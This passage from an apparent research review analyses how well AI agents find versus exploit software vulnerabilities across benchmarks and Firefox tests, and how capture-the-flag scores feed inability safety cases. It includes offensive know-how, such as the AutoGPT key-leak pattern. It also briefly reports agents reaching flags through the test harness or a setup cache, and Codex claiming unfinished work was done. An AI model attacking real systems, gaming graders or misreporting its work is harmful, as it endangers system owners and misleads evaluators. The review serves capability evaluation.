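The models, budgets and grading rules differ between experiments, so only large differences between rows mean much. For websites seen from outside, the evidence fairly clearly suggests that knowing a vulnerability's location helps more than knowing its type. The agent has to find the vulnerable page before it can attack it, but once there it can quickly try the common types of attack.

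Knowing the type of flaw may help more when the agent has the source code. The ratio of 1.7 in BountyBench rests on only ten extra successes, but it is plausible because an agent that knows the type can search the code for operations that usually cause such a flaw, which helps locate it. A title still helps much more, probably because it tends to name a feature or a function.

For memory errors in C and C++, the evidence doesn't yet show whether the flaw's type or its location helps more, because CyberGym gives both in the same sentence. Agents do better when they also get the crash trace, which suggests that a more exact location helps even when they already have a rough one. But the trace also shows the path the program takes to the flaw, which may be harder to work out than the location in a large program.

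None of the four experiments measures how much explaining a flaw's cause helps by itself. A patch also reveals the exact lines, and a bug report also gives the steps for triggering the flaw. AXE's failures suggest that explaining the cause could help, since in the most common failure the agent knew the flaw's line and type but misunderstood what the flaw allowed. A fairly simple test would be to give agents one sentence about the cause, with the names of functions and pages removed, and compare the result with a run in which they got only the location.

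The experiments also don't measure the value of knowing that a flaw exists at all, because every target had at least one.

The official rules for CVE entries require the type of flaw but not the faulty page or function. If location helps an attacker more than type, two entries that both meet the rules could help an agent by very different amounts, depending on whether the writer named the page or function. A study that uses CVE texts as its descriptions should report how many of them include that detail.

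### A rough idea of the subject

In August 2026, the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy described how agents had found a flaw from only a rough idea of its subject, which is a vaguer hint than any of these and the smallest on record. There was no matching run without the hint, so it's unclear whether the agents needed it, and one success doesn't show how often such a vague hint fails. The closest test in the staged experiments is BountyBench's type label, which describes the kind of mistake but not the part of the program it affects. A stage that named only the affected part would show whether Madhavapeddy's experience is typical.

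## Is finding a flaw still harder than exploiting it?

Fang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. That was a reasonable reading of their results, but most of the public exploits for the flaws they tested were only a few lines long, so the experiment couldn't show whether this also holds for flaws that are hard to exploit. In 2026, several teams measured the two steps separately on a wider range of software and found that which step was harder depended on the target.

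### Twenty-two flaws, two exploits

The clearest case of finding a flaw becoming easier than exploiting it came from the Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for flaws in Firefox using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model first looked for known CVEs in old versions and found many, but it might have read about those in training, so the team then had it search the current version, where any flaw would be new.

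Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops the browser, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. The model found the first in twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and reported it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that caused crashes.

The team then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found and asked for working exploits, which had to read and write a file on the target machine. It succeeded twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total, or roughly $2,000 per exploit. The researchers estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much. Both exploits worked only in a test setting with some of the browser's defences removed, most importantly the sandbox, which confines the code that handles a web page so that a flaw there doesn't expose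 the rest of the computer.

The 22 and the 2 can't be compared as success rates because they come from different tasks. The 22 came from a search of nearly 6,000 files. Nobody knows how many flaws those files contain, so the model could have missed most of them and still found 22. For the exploitation task, it had to work with particular flaws, some of which may be impossible to exploit. Mozilla's staff also helped by sorting through 112 reports and explaining which kinds were worth sending. The experiment does show that Opus 4.6 could find far more Firefox flaws than it could exploit.

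Ben Asher and colleagues predicted that this gap would not last long, and they were right. Anthropic turned the exercise into a regular test, still without the browser's sandbox. Each model gets five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts (98%) in September, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5.

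Mythos 5.1's score of 98% measures something easier than exploiting whichever Firefox flaw turns up. The model may look through all the crashes and choose the most promising one, so a few very usable flaws can account for most of the successes. *Firefox 147*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card from April, reports that with the two easiest flaws removed, the earlier Mythos Preview made at least some progress in 85.2% of attempts but achieved full code execution in only 4.4%. The September results don't include this check. The 98% is still worrying, because an attacker may need only one usable flaw.

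### From a crash to control

Most of the flaws in these browser tests are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. To turn a crash into an exploit, an attacker usually has to control which bytes the program overwrites and where, then use that control to make the program run the attacker's instructions. Modern systems make each stage harder by loading programs at unpredictable addresses, checking for overwritten data, and isolating the parts most exposed to attack.

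ExploitBench scores this work stage by stage. Lee and Brumley divide it into 16 capabilities in five tiers, with tier 5 the easiest:

| Tier | What the agent has to demonstrate |
|---|---|
| 5 | Its input runs the code that the patch changed |
| 4 | Its input triggers the flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the fixed one |
| 3 | It can manipulate memory inside the area that V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, walls off |
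| 2 | It can find or change memory outside that area |
| 1 | It can redirect the program and run its own code |

A program grades the agents. To test whether an agent can read memory, for example, the program hides a random number and checks whether the agent's code retrieves it. It repeats the test with different memory layouts so that an agent can't pass by memorising an address.

The patch gives the agents most of what they need to find the flaw, but they still face V8's normal defences. In May 2026, eight publicly available models routinely reached the vulnerable code and triggered crashes. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, got past the walled-off area, and it did so on only one flaw. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code.

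The public models' results depended heavily on the kind of flaw. Several of the models made progress on errors in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser. None built even the tier 3 capabilities from flaws in V8's compiler, where an attacker has to work out how the engine rewrites code while it runs. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds of flaw.

Memory of published exploits doesn't explain all of Mythos Preview's success. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw for which the known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the same approach with the author of an earlier exploit, but they had dismissed it as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information about it.

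The scores rose quickly. In September, Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new model that month, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the same model, reports 39.0% on a version of the benchmark rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, the original 41 flaws can no longer be used to measure improvement in the strongest models.

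### Starting from a working trigger

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested exploitation on a larger scale, with 898 flaws in three kinds of software. The agent gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Within two hours, it has to run code with privileges it shouldn't have and use them to read a secret. A second agent then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

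The two strongest models were Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The researchers first tested them with standard defences turned off, then reran the solved cases with the defences on:

| Software | Flaws | Mythos Preview, defences off | Of these, solved with defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | Of these, solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 (21%) | 25 | 71 (14%) | 10 |
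| V8 | 185 | 38 (21%) | 17 | 27 (15%) | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6%) | 3 | 22 (11%) | 8 |
| All | 898 | 157 (17%) | 45 | 120 (13%) | 21 |

Although neither model had to find the flaws, both failed to exploit more than four fifths of them. Some of those failures were unavoidable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's developers privately estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow code execution. If the share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

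The kernel, the core of the operating system, was the hardest target for both models. Many processes share its memory, which makes the layout hard to predict, and some flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control. A failed attempt also tends to crash the whole machine and leave little information about what went wrong. V8 was no harder than ordinary programs for either model, at least with its defences off. That may be partly because some of the V8 flaws were reported by human researchers, who tend to report more serious ones.

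GPT-5.5 obtained the secret in 210 cases, but in 90 of them it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. Mythos Preview did this in 69 of its 226 successful cases. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the first. Occasionally it decided that the supplied flaw was unusable and looked for another. In those cases, finding and exploiting a second flaw was easier than exploiting the first, although the agents may have already known about some flaws in these old versions.

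Time and money affect these scores too. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the cases, and when the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours per case, it was still succeeding on more cases well after the second hour. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per case, or about $260 per successful exploit when failures are included. Opus 4.6 cost about $1,300 per successful exploit on the same basis, close to what its Firefox exploits had cost.

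Newer models also do much better here. The noze review gives GPT-6 Astra's ExploitGym score as 42.4%. If the developers' estimate is right, that is about two thirds of the flaws that can be exploited at all.

### Two tests that score both steps

ExploitGym and ExploitBench measure exploitation but provide no comparable score for finding flaws. Two other tests from 2026 measure both steps on the same software with the same model, and they give opposite results on which step is harder.

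The first is AgentXploit-Bench, which contains 72 known flaws in 12 open-source AI-agent projects. In *AgentXploit*, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex in three modes and averaged the results over three runs:

| Mode | What the agent gets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding only | The source code | 71.8% |
| Exploiting only | A description of the flaw, the dangerous operation, the goal and a running copy | 88.0% |
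| Both | The source code and a running copy | 59.3% |

The first two rates multiply to 63%, close to the 59.3% the agent achieved when it had to both find and exploit a flaw. By the researchers' count, in one run the agent never found 20 of the 72 flaws, and it found but failed to exploit another 9. It therefore found 72% of the flaws and exploited 83% of those it found.

Finding was still the harder step here, but by a smaller margin than for the 2024 agent, which identified only a third of its flaws, working without the source code. The difference between the two steps might be due to chance. In a single run with about 20 failures at finding and 9 at exploiting, the p-value would be between 0.001 and 0.06, depending on how many flaws the agent failed on at both steps.

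The finding score is also strict. It counts only the listed flaw, so the agent got no credit for eight other real vulnerabilities it found. More persistence would probably help too. The researchers compared their system with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the same model. In 92 of 216 runs, Codex said it had finished when it had not succeeded, usually with budget left. With a larger budget and an instruction to continue, its success rate at the full task rose from 38.4% to 46.3%.

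Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test points the other way. It covers about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. An entry point is a small program that feeds input into a project's code, and the model gets one with no clue about where a flaw might be. It earns 0.2 for causing a memory-error crash, more for gaining some control over memory, and 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next. These are the results in the September system card:

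| Model | Attempts in which it found a flaw | Times it took full control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |

Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in almost 80% of its attempts but took full control on only about 2% of the targets. The three models were equally good at finding flaws, so any progress between them was in exploitation. The difference between 17 and 4 is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.007), but the difference between 17 and 13 easily could be.

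The test probably exaggerates how much harder exploitation is. Any memory-error crash counts as finding a flaw, and many such crashes can never lead to full control. The number of targets that allow full control is unknown, so 17 could be a poor result or close to the maximum.

### Why the order depends on the software

The flaws in AgentXploit-Bench mostly resemble web flaws. The program carries out an operation that it should refuse, such as opening a private file or running a command. Once an attacker knows how to request the operation, they often have little left to build.

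The hard part is noticing the mistake, because the program doesn't crash. In AutoGPT, for example, a function for copying code adds the user's GitHub access key to a web address without checking that the address belongs to GitHub. Anyone who can supply the address can have the key sent to their own server. Codex read this function but didn't work out where the key could end up, and moved on to a file about generating images.

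Memory errors, by contrast, are easier to find than to exploit. A crash immediately shows the agent that it has found something, so it can try thousands of inputs and keep the ones that cause a crash. Ben Asher and colleagues say that Claude works best when it can check its own work like this. Exploiting the error then takes a series of further steps, and a mistake in any of them can end the attack.

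Recent results on finding flaws fit this explanation. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 250 real codebases in which the researchers had planted vulnerabilities. The agents had to repair the vulnerabilities without being told their type, location or number. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67% of the tasks in a single attempt. It passed 75% of the tasks in C and C++, the languages where memory errors are most common, while no agent passed more than 59% of the Python tasks. Two of the hardest categories were login systems and the handling of web requests, where a mistake rarely causes a crash.

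A repair has to block the attack, so an agent that passes has almost certainly found the flaw. The rate for finding alone is probably above 67%, because an agent can find a flaw and still fail to repair it. Memorization doesn't explain the result, since Opus 5.5 did equally well on the 150 tasks that the researchers have kept private. But CWE-bench has no exploitation stage, so it can't directly compare finding a flaw with exploiting it.

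Better tools may also make it easier to find flaws that don't cause crashes. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write a detector for each class of flaw, based on known examples. The detectors search a program for ways an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation. Agents then try to confirm each suspected flaw with a working attack. Antiproof detected 44 of the 46 flaws taken from BountyBench, and all 20 in a set that real attackers had exploited. It outperformed the other scanners the researchers tested by more than 60 percentage points.

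On BountyBench, the best agent given no hints succeeded on only 5 of 40 flaws. But that agent had to produce a working exploit, while Antiproof's score measures detection. Its designers also tuned the detectors to miss as few flaws as possible and accepted more false alarms, which makes the confirmation stage important. Across 50 widely used systems, Antiproof produced 510 working proofs of an attack. The team selected 100 findings for manual review and has received 12 new CVE numbers so far.

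Flaws, even memory errors, are also harder and more expensive to find once others have searched the software thoroughly and the easy ones are gone. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily audited and had already been checked by other AI scanners. Shakevsky and colleagues cite another case, in which Anthropic spent a total of $20,000 running a Mythos model about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD.

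Whether finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it also depends on what counts as an exploit. All the models that Lee and Brumley tested in May 2026 could routinely trigger V8 flaws, but almost none could use the flaws to run code. Many web tests, such as CVE-Bench, count attacks that fall short of running code.

### What a fair comparison would need

To compare finding and exploiting fairly, researchers would have to test the same model on the same flaws, with the same budget for each step, and score both steps. AgentXploit-Bench comes closest, but its budget comparison is between two systems, not between the two steps.

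Budgets matter because spending can look like skill. Epoch AI reports that 21 large organisations disclosed 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than their 2025 average, shortly after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. That access came with up to $100 million in credits, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than its predecessors at exploitation, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. (In Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Anthropic reports that its November model is better at finding flaws.)

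Every flaw in the test should also be one that someone has already exploited. Otherwise the agent gets credit for finding flaws it could never exploit, and loses points for failing to exploit them. The exploitation step should cover all the flaws, including those the agent failed to find, because the ones it finds by itself may be easier to exploit.

False alarms must count against the finding score, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by reporting every function in a program. The AgentXploit researchers checked every report in only one project, where two of the five were false.

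Tests on real systems often don't report separate scores for finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real software but failed most of the medium and hard challenges. It could have failed at either step, depending on the challenge.

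## What do these results mean for reading capture-the-flag scores?

A capture-the-flag score combines finding a vulnerability with exploiting it, and whoever built the exercise has usually done part of the finding already. AI companies have reported these scores for years as evidence of how well a model could attack real systems. To interpret the scores properly, readers need to know how much of a vulnerability description the exercise provides.

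*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is the best-documented example, with 40 tasks taken from four competitions for professionals. The agent works in a Linux terminal. Its prompt includes the sentence "You do not know anything about this problem so far", which isn't quite true.

### What the exercise gives away

The target in a task called MOTP is a login page protected by one-time passwords. The prompt gives the server's address and lists eight files, which are the site's code with a dummy flag in place of the real one. One file contains the username and password. Another, whose name shows that it handles the one-time passwords, contains the faulty check. An agent could read all eight files in a few minutes, whereas the median program in CyberGym has 1,117 files.

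The challenge *It Has Begun* has no vulnerability to find. The flag is hidden in pieces in a short script, and the agent has to find, decode and join them. GPT-4o solved the challenge when its software made it comment on each result before acting. It decoded one piece and used the flag format given in the prompt to rule out that piece as the whole flag. In three runs without the comments, it submitted an incomplete or undecoded piece as its answer. An attacker on a real system has no equivalent format to check results against.

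A flaw can be hard to see even in a small target. Robust CBC is a cryptography task that took the fastest human team 24 hours and 54 minutes to solve. The solver must combine several separate insights. No model solved it, even with hints that named one of the techniques.

Competitors normally see each task listed under a category. Cybench's prompt doesn't state the category, but file names can reveal it. For example, the agent's file in the task Urgent has "forensics" in its name.

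| What the attacker knows | Target with no information | Typical Cybench task | CVE text |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | No | Yes, and that someone has exploited it | Yes |
| Where it is | No | In a few files or on one server | In a named product, sometimes a named component |
| What type it is | No | Often implied by the category or file names | Usually |
| What success looks like | No | The exact format of the flag | The impact |
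| The product's history (old versions, patches, advisories) | Only if the product is known | Usually none | Usually linked |
| A published exploit for this flaw | No | Not during the competition | Sometimes |

A capture-the-flag task therefore falls between the two conditions in the 2024 experiment. It can narrow down the flaw's location more than a CVE description does, because eight files are much less to search than a whole product. But it usually includes less information about the cause, and the agent can't compare the software with a patched version or adapt someone else's attack.

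The last row of the table changes once the competition is over. Zhang and colleagues favoured competitions whose organisers had published good solutions, and all the tasks were public by March 2024. The training data of a model trained since then may include those solutions, much as it may include information about an old CVE.

### Adding more hints

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of Cybench with extra guidance, in which they split each task into a series of questions. The answer to the last question is the flag. In the MOTP task, the agent has to name the file with the credentials, the file with the faulty check, the part of the code that is wrong and the type of input that gets past the check.

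The questions give the agent hints even when it answers them incorrectly. GPT-4o named the wrong file for the faulty check, but the next question included the right file name, and the model then captured the flag. In the LockTalk task, a question revealed that changing one field in a login token would give administrator access, and the answer format showed that the field's name had four characters. These hints help the agent exploit the flaw as well as find it.

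In 2024, eight models tried the tasks both ways, with a single attempt at each:

| Model | Flags captured without hints (of 40) | Flags captured with hints (of 40) | Average share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 | 29% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 | 37% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 | 20% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 | 15% |
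| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 8% |
| All eight | 31 | 35 | |

Across 320 runs in each condition, the hints added four flags, which could easily be chance. The researchers then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts per task with each of four versions of the agent software. Hints raised the score in six of the eight combinations of model and software and lowered it in none. The total rose from 51 flags to 64.

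That is an increase of about a quarter, whereas a short description nearly tripled GPT-4.1's success rate on real software in CyberGym. One would expect the smaller effect if capture-the-flag tasks are already designed in a way that makes the flaw much easier to find.

Other explanations are possible. Without hints, the agent could spend all 15 of its actions on getting the flag. With hints, it had five actions per question, so it had only five for the last step. The models were also weak, and a hint about where to look is little use to an agent that can't complete the remaining steps. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share of the questions correctly but captured only four flags.

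The hints did help with harder tasks. Without them, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With them, GPT-4o solved MOTP, which had taken about 52 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken just over two hours. (These are the times of the first team to finish, sometimes out of thousands of teams, so a typical competitor would need longer. GPT-4o may also have seen MOTP in training.)

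### Where Cybench scores stand now

In 2024, the best score without hints was 17.5% for a single attempt. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that, on 37 of the 40 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93%, Opus 4.5 scored 79% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 60%. In April, Claude Mythos Preview solved each of 35 tasks in all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the strongest models. It had also found that its grader marked some correct answers as wrong, so some of its earlier scores were too low.

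A test can't rank strong models if they all pass it. According to Epoch AI, some people thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview partly because scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks they first used to compare the two. The difference became clear on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Scores below the maximum can also mislead, because companies count attempts differently. Opus 4.6 scored 93% with a single attempt per task and 100% with 30. OpenAI usually counts a capture-the-flag task as solved if at least one of 12 attempts works. Comparing one company's single-attempt score with another's 12-attempt score would give only weak evidence of which model was better.

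### Two models that change places

If a target has one flaw, an agent's chance of success is the chance that it finds the flaw multiplied by the chance that it can exploit a flaw it has found. Suppose Model A finds 5% of flaws and can exploit 80% of those it finds, while Model B finds 40% and can exploit 50% of those.

If the testers point out the flaw, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 50%. If they don't, A succeeds 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.8) and B 20% (0.4 × 0.5). A looks much stronger in the first test, but B is five times as likely to succeed when nobody points out the flaw.

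A capture-the-flag task falls somewhere between those tests. Suppose that working with a few files, one of which must contain a flaw, raises A's chance of finding it to 60% and B's to 90%:

| | Flaw pointed out | Capture-the-flag task | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 48% | 4% |
| Model B | 50% | 45% | 20% |

Anyone who saw only the middle column would conclude that the models were about equally dangerous. A scores higher than B whenever it finds flaws more than 62.5% as often as B does (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Smaller targets bring the two finding rates closer together, so an easy search favours the model that is better at exploiting.

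The calculation also works in reverse. If a hint supplies the whole of the finding step and nothing else, dividing the score without it by the score with it gives the agent's chance of finding the flaw unaided. For model B, that is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. Doing the same with the published results gives rough estimates:

| Test | Without the hint | With the hint | Implied chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
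| GPT-4 agent, 15 real flaws (2024) | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, CyberGym | 3.5% | 9.4% | 37% |
| Two models, Cybench, three attempts | 51 of 320 | 64 of 320 | 80% |
| Eight models, Cybench, one attempt | 31 of 320 | 35 of 320 | 89% |

The hints differ between these tests, and none replaces only the step of finding the flaw, so the percentages shouldn't be taken literally. For example, the 2024 agent identified a third of the flaws it was tested on, not 8%. The gap between the real software and the exercises is still large and in the expected direction. The Cybench agents seem to have lost little by having to find the flaw themselves.

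### When multiplying misleads

The calculation for models A and B assumes that the target has only one flaw. Real software often has several, and exploiting any one of them may be enough. If a target had ten independent flaws like the one in the example, A would exploit at least one 34% of the time and B 89%. An agent that is free to choose can also pick the easiest flaw, as AutoGPT apparently did when it scored higher on CVE-Bench without the description. In that case, it is incorrect to multiply by the chance of exploiting one particular flaw.

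Even a capture-the-flag task can be solved in an unintended way, because the grader checks only for the secret string. While building Cybench, Zhang and colleagues found one agent entering the server through the software that ran the test and another reading the flag from a cache left over from setup. They fixed both problems. An agent that gets the flag in one of these ways shows some skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure.

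The same limit on time or actions may also cover both finding and exploiting the flaw. An agent that has been told about the flaw can spend all its time on the exploit, whereas an agent that has to search may have only a few actions left when it finds the flaw. If this reduced model A's success rate at exploiting from 80% to 40%, its overall chance of success would be 2%, half the 4% given by simple multiplication.

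Multiplying an agent's success rates for finding and exploiting flaws can also underestimate its overall success rate if the flaws it finds are the ones it can exploit most easily. This error may partly cancel out errors in the other direction. On AgentXploit-Bench, the product of the two rates was close to the agent's actual result.

A five-attempt score from a capture-the-flag test, where finding the flaw is easy, will exaggerate how much repeated attempts would help against a larger target. An agent that overlooks a flaw once tends to overlook it again, as the simple agent did on CVE-Bench. If every attempt were an independent chance to find and exploit the flaw, five attempts would raise A's success rate from 4% to 18% and B's from 20% to 67%. But if each agent kept missing the same flaws, so that A could never find more than 5% of them, five attempts would raise A's rate only to 5% and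 B's to 39%.

### Agents built for exercises, tried on real software

A capture-the-flag score measures a model and its agent software together. The software determines which tools the model can use, how much information it retains and when it has to stop, and can lower a score for reasons unrelated to security.

One version of the Cybench software let the model type directly into a live terminal. Measured over three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20.0% with this version, up from 17.5%, while GPT-4o scored 10.0%, down from 17.5%. GPT-4o often left out the equivalent of the Enter key, so those commands never ran. In one run, it concluded from the lack of output that the terminal was broken.

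CVE-Bench provides some evidence that agents designed for capture-the-flag exercises do badly on real websites. Cy-Agent, which comes from the capture-the-flag benchmark Cybench, did worst of the three agents tested. Given the vulnerability description and five attempts, it exploited one of the 40 flaws, while the best agent exploited about five. Zhu and colleagues attributed its poor result to a design that suits focused tasks with a clear target, whereas a website needs a lot of exploration even when the agent has a short description of the flaw. Cy-Agent also tended to scan every port on the server, although the prompt specified which one to use.

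The agent's memory design makes this explanation plausible. In Cybench, the agent sees only the original prompt and its last three exchanges, plus any notes it copies forward. That may be enough for a task with eight files, but on a large website the agent could easily lose track of a page it saw ten actions earlier.

The Cybench agent exploited one flaw and the best agent exploited five, but this difference could be chance. The p-value is about 0.13 if the best agent's five include the flaw that the Cybench agent exploited. With the description, the Cybench agent also processed less input per task, about 143,000 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 643,000 for T-Agent, the team of specialists.

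In CyberGym, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found similar success rates for two agents built for capture-the-flag tasks, EnIGMA and the Cybench agent, and two general coding agents, OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex. All four used GPT-4.1, with budgets that averaged about $2 per task. Designing an agent for capture-the-flag tasks neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt its performance.

These results don't necessarily conflict. CyberGym's agents had the source code and a description that usually gave the flaw's rough location and cause, so the task looked more like a capture-the-flag exercise. On CVE-Bench, agents had to explore a running website from outside. Agents built for capture-the-flag exercises did poorly on CVE-Bench and about as well as the others on CyberGym, as we would expect if they are mainly bad at exploring. A direct test would run all four agents on CyberGym without the description,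 but Wang and colleagues report that condition only for OpenHands.

The four agents also succeeded on different flaws. Together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best agent alone. Some of that gain would come from having four attempts instead of one, but the combined result was not compared with four attempts by the same agent.

Changing the model made a much bigger difference than changing the agent software. With OpenHands as the agent, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of CyberGym's tasks, while three models trained specifically for software engineering solved 2% or less. The Cybench agent also scored higher with a newer model. *CyberEvolver* lists it at 12.5% on CVE-Bench when given the description and running DeepSeek-V3.1, up from 2.5% with GPT-4o, although the benchmark had changed in the meantime. A poor result with old agent software is therefore weak evidence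 about a newer model, even on the same test.

### The same models outside the exercises

A model can score well on exercises and still rarely produce working exploits for real software. Opus 4.6 scored 93% on Cybench and 67% on CyberGym (74% according to a later correction that Epoch AI cites), but it produced only two working exploits in the several hundred Firefox attempts described earlier.

Difficulty finding the flaws can't explain the Firefox result, because the model already had them. Exploiting them was much harder than what most of the exercises require. Only two of Cybench's 40 tasks are in the category for taking control of a program, while 16 are about cryptography. A model can therefore have a high average score on Cybench and still be bad at building browser exploits. Capture-the-flag tasks can also make flaws easier to exploit, as well as easier to find.

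A more recent model shows a similar split. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 medium and hard challenges in the company's Atomic suite at least once. It solved only 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no intended route.

GPT-6 Astra then solved 20 of the 22 Atomic challenges, two fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular found that it did better on FrontierCyber's easy, medium and hard challenges. The average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-stage attacks, also rose from 27% to 59%. Someone who looked only at the Atomic results would have missed the improvement and might have concluded that the newer model was slightly worse.

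Other groups are also moving towards more realistic tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz and the testing company Vals AI are developing new benchmarks for offensive skills. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding defenders who respond during the attack. Most capture-the-flag tasks have no such defenders, so an agent can fail hundreds of times without being blocked. A high score on these exercises, with or without a vulnerability description, therefore doesn't show whether an agent could succeed before someone noticed.

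## Can failure without the description show that a model is not dangerous?

Fang and colleagues welcomed the finding that GPT-4 needed the CVE description to do well, and the sentence reporting their 7% result begins with "Fortunately". Someone could go further and argue from this result that the model is safe. AI developers make this kind of argument about dangerous skills. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an inability argument, in which the developer claims that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.

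An inability argument is one way to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases date from 1965, when Britain formally introduced them for the nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.

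### How to build a cyber inability argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out what the argument would look like for cyberattacks. They chose inability because it is the simplest argument available, and because developers were already relying on it, often without spelling it out. A developer could instead argue that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm (control), or that the model would reliably choose not to (trustworthiness). The template has four main steps:

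1. *Pick the easiest ways to cause harm.* In the main example, the model helps a technical person with no security expertise to find or exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. A model that can't help with the easiest attacks probably can't help with harder ones.
2. *Choose tasks that stand in for the harm.* Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.
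3. *Decide what score would be worrying.* This requires knowing how well the non-expert and the apprentice would do with only an internet search to help them.
4. *Run the tests, and show that they brought out everything the model can do.*

The template also lists "defeaters", which are ways the argument could fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on. A developer who published only results from tests without the vulnerability description would be open to this objection. Scores on separate sets of tasks might also miss what a model can do when it combines the skills.

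Scoring the two skills separately is much better than giving a single score, but the template is ambiguous about how to combine them. Goemans and colleagues call the tasks adequate if a model's failure "in either task suite" means the risk is of no concern. They probably mean that the model must fail both, since the template includes a claim about each. If failing one were enough, a model could pass because it was bad at finding flaws, even if it exploited every flaw it was told about.

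A high score with the description doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, because the third step depends on what the model adds to what people can already do. Fang and colleagues estimated that an expert would need about 30 minutes per flaw and cost $25, compared with $8.80 for the agent. GPT-4 would therefore mostly save an expert money. They didn't compare the agent with non-experts, who might have managed many of the attacks with a search engine, given how short the public exploits were.

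### What OpenAI concluded about its own models

OpenAI has used the same kind of reasoning in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, with no human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol and the models before it reached only the level below, "High", which amounts to an inability argument about the most serious attacks.

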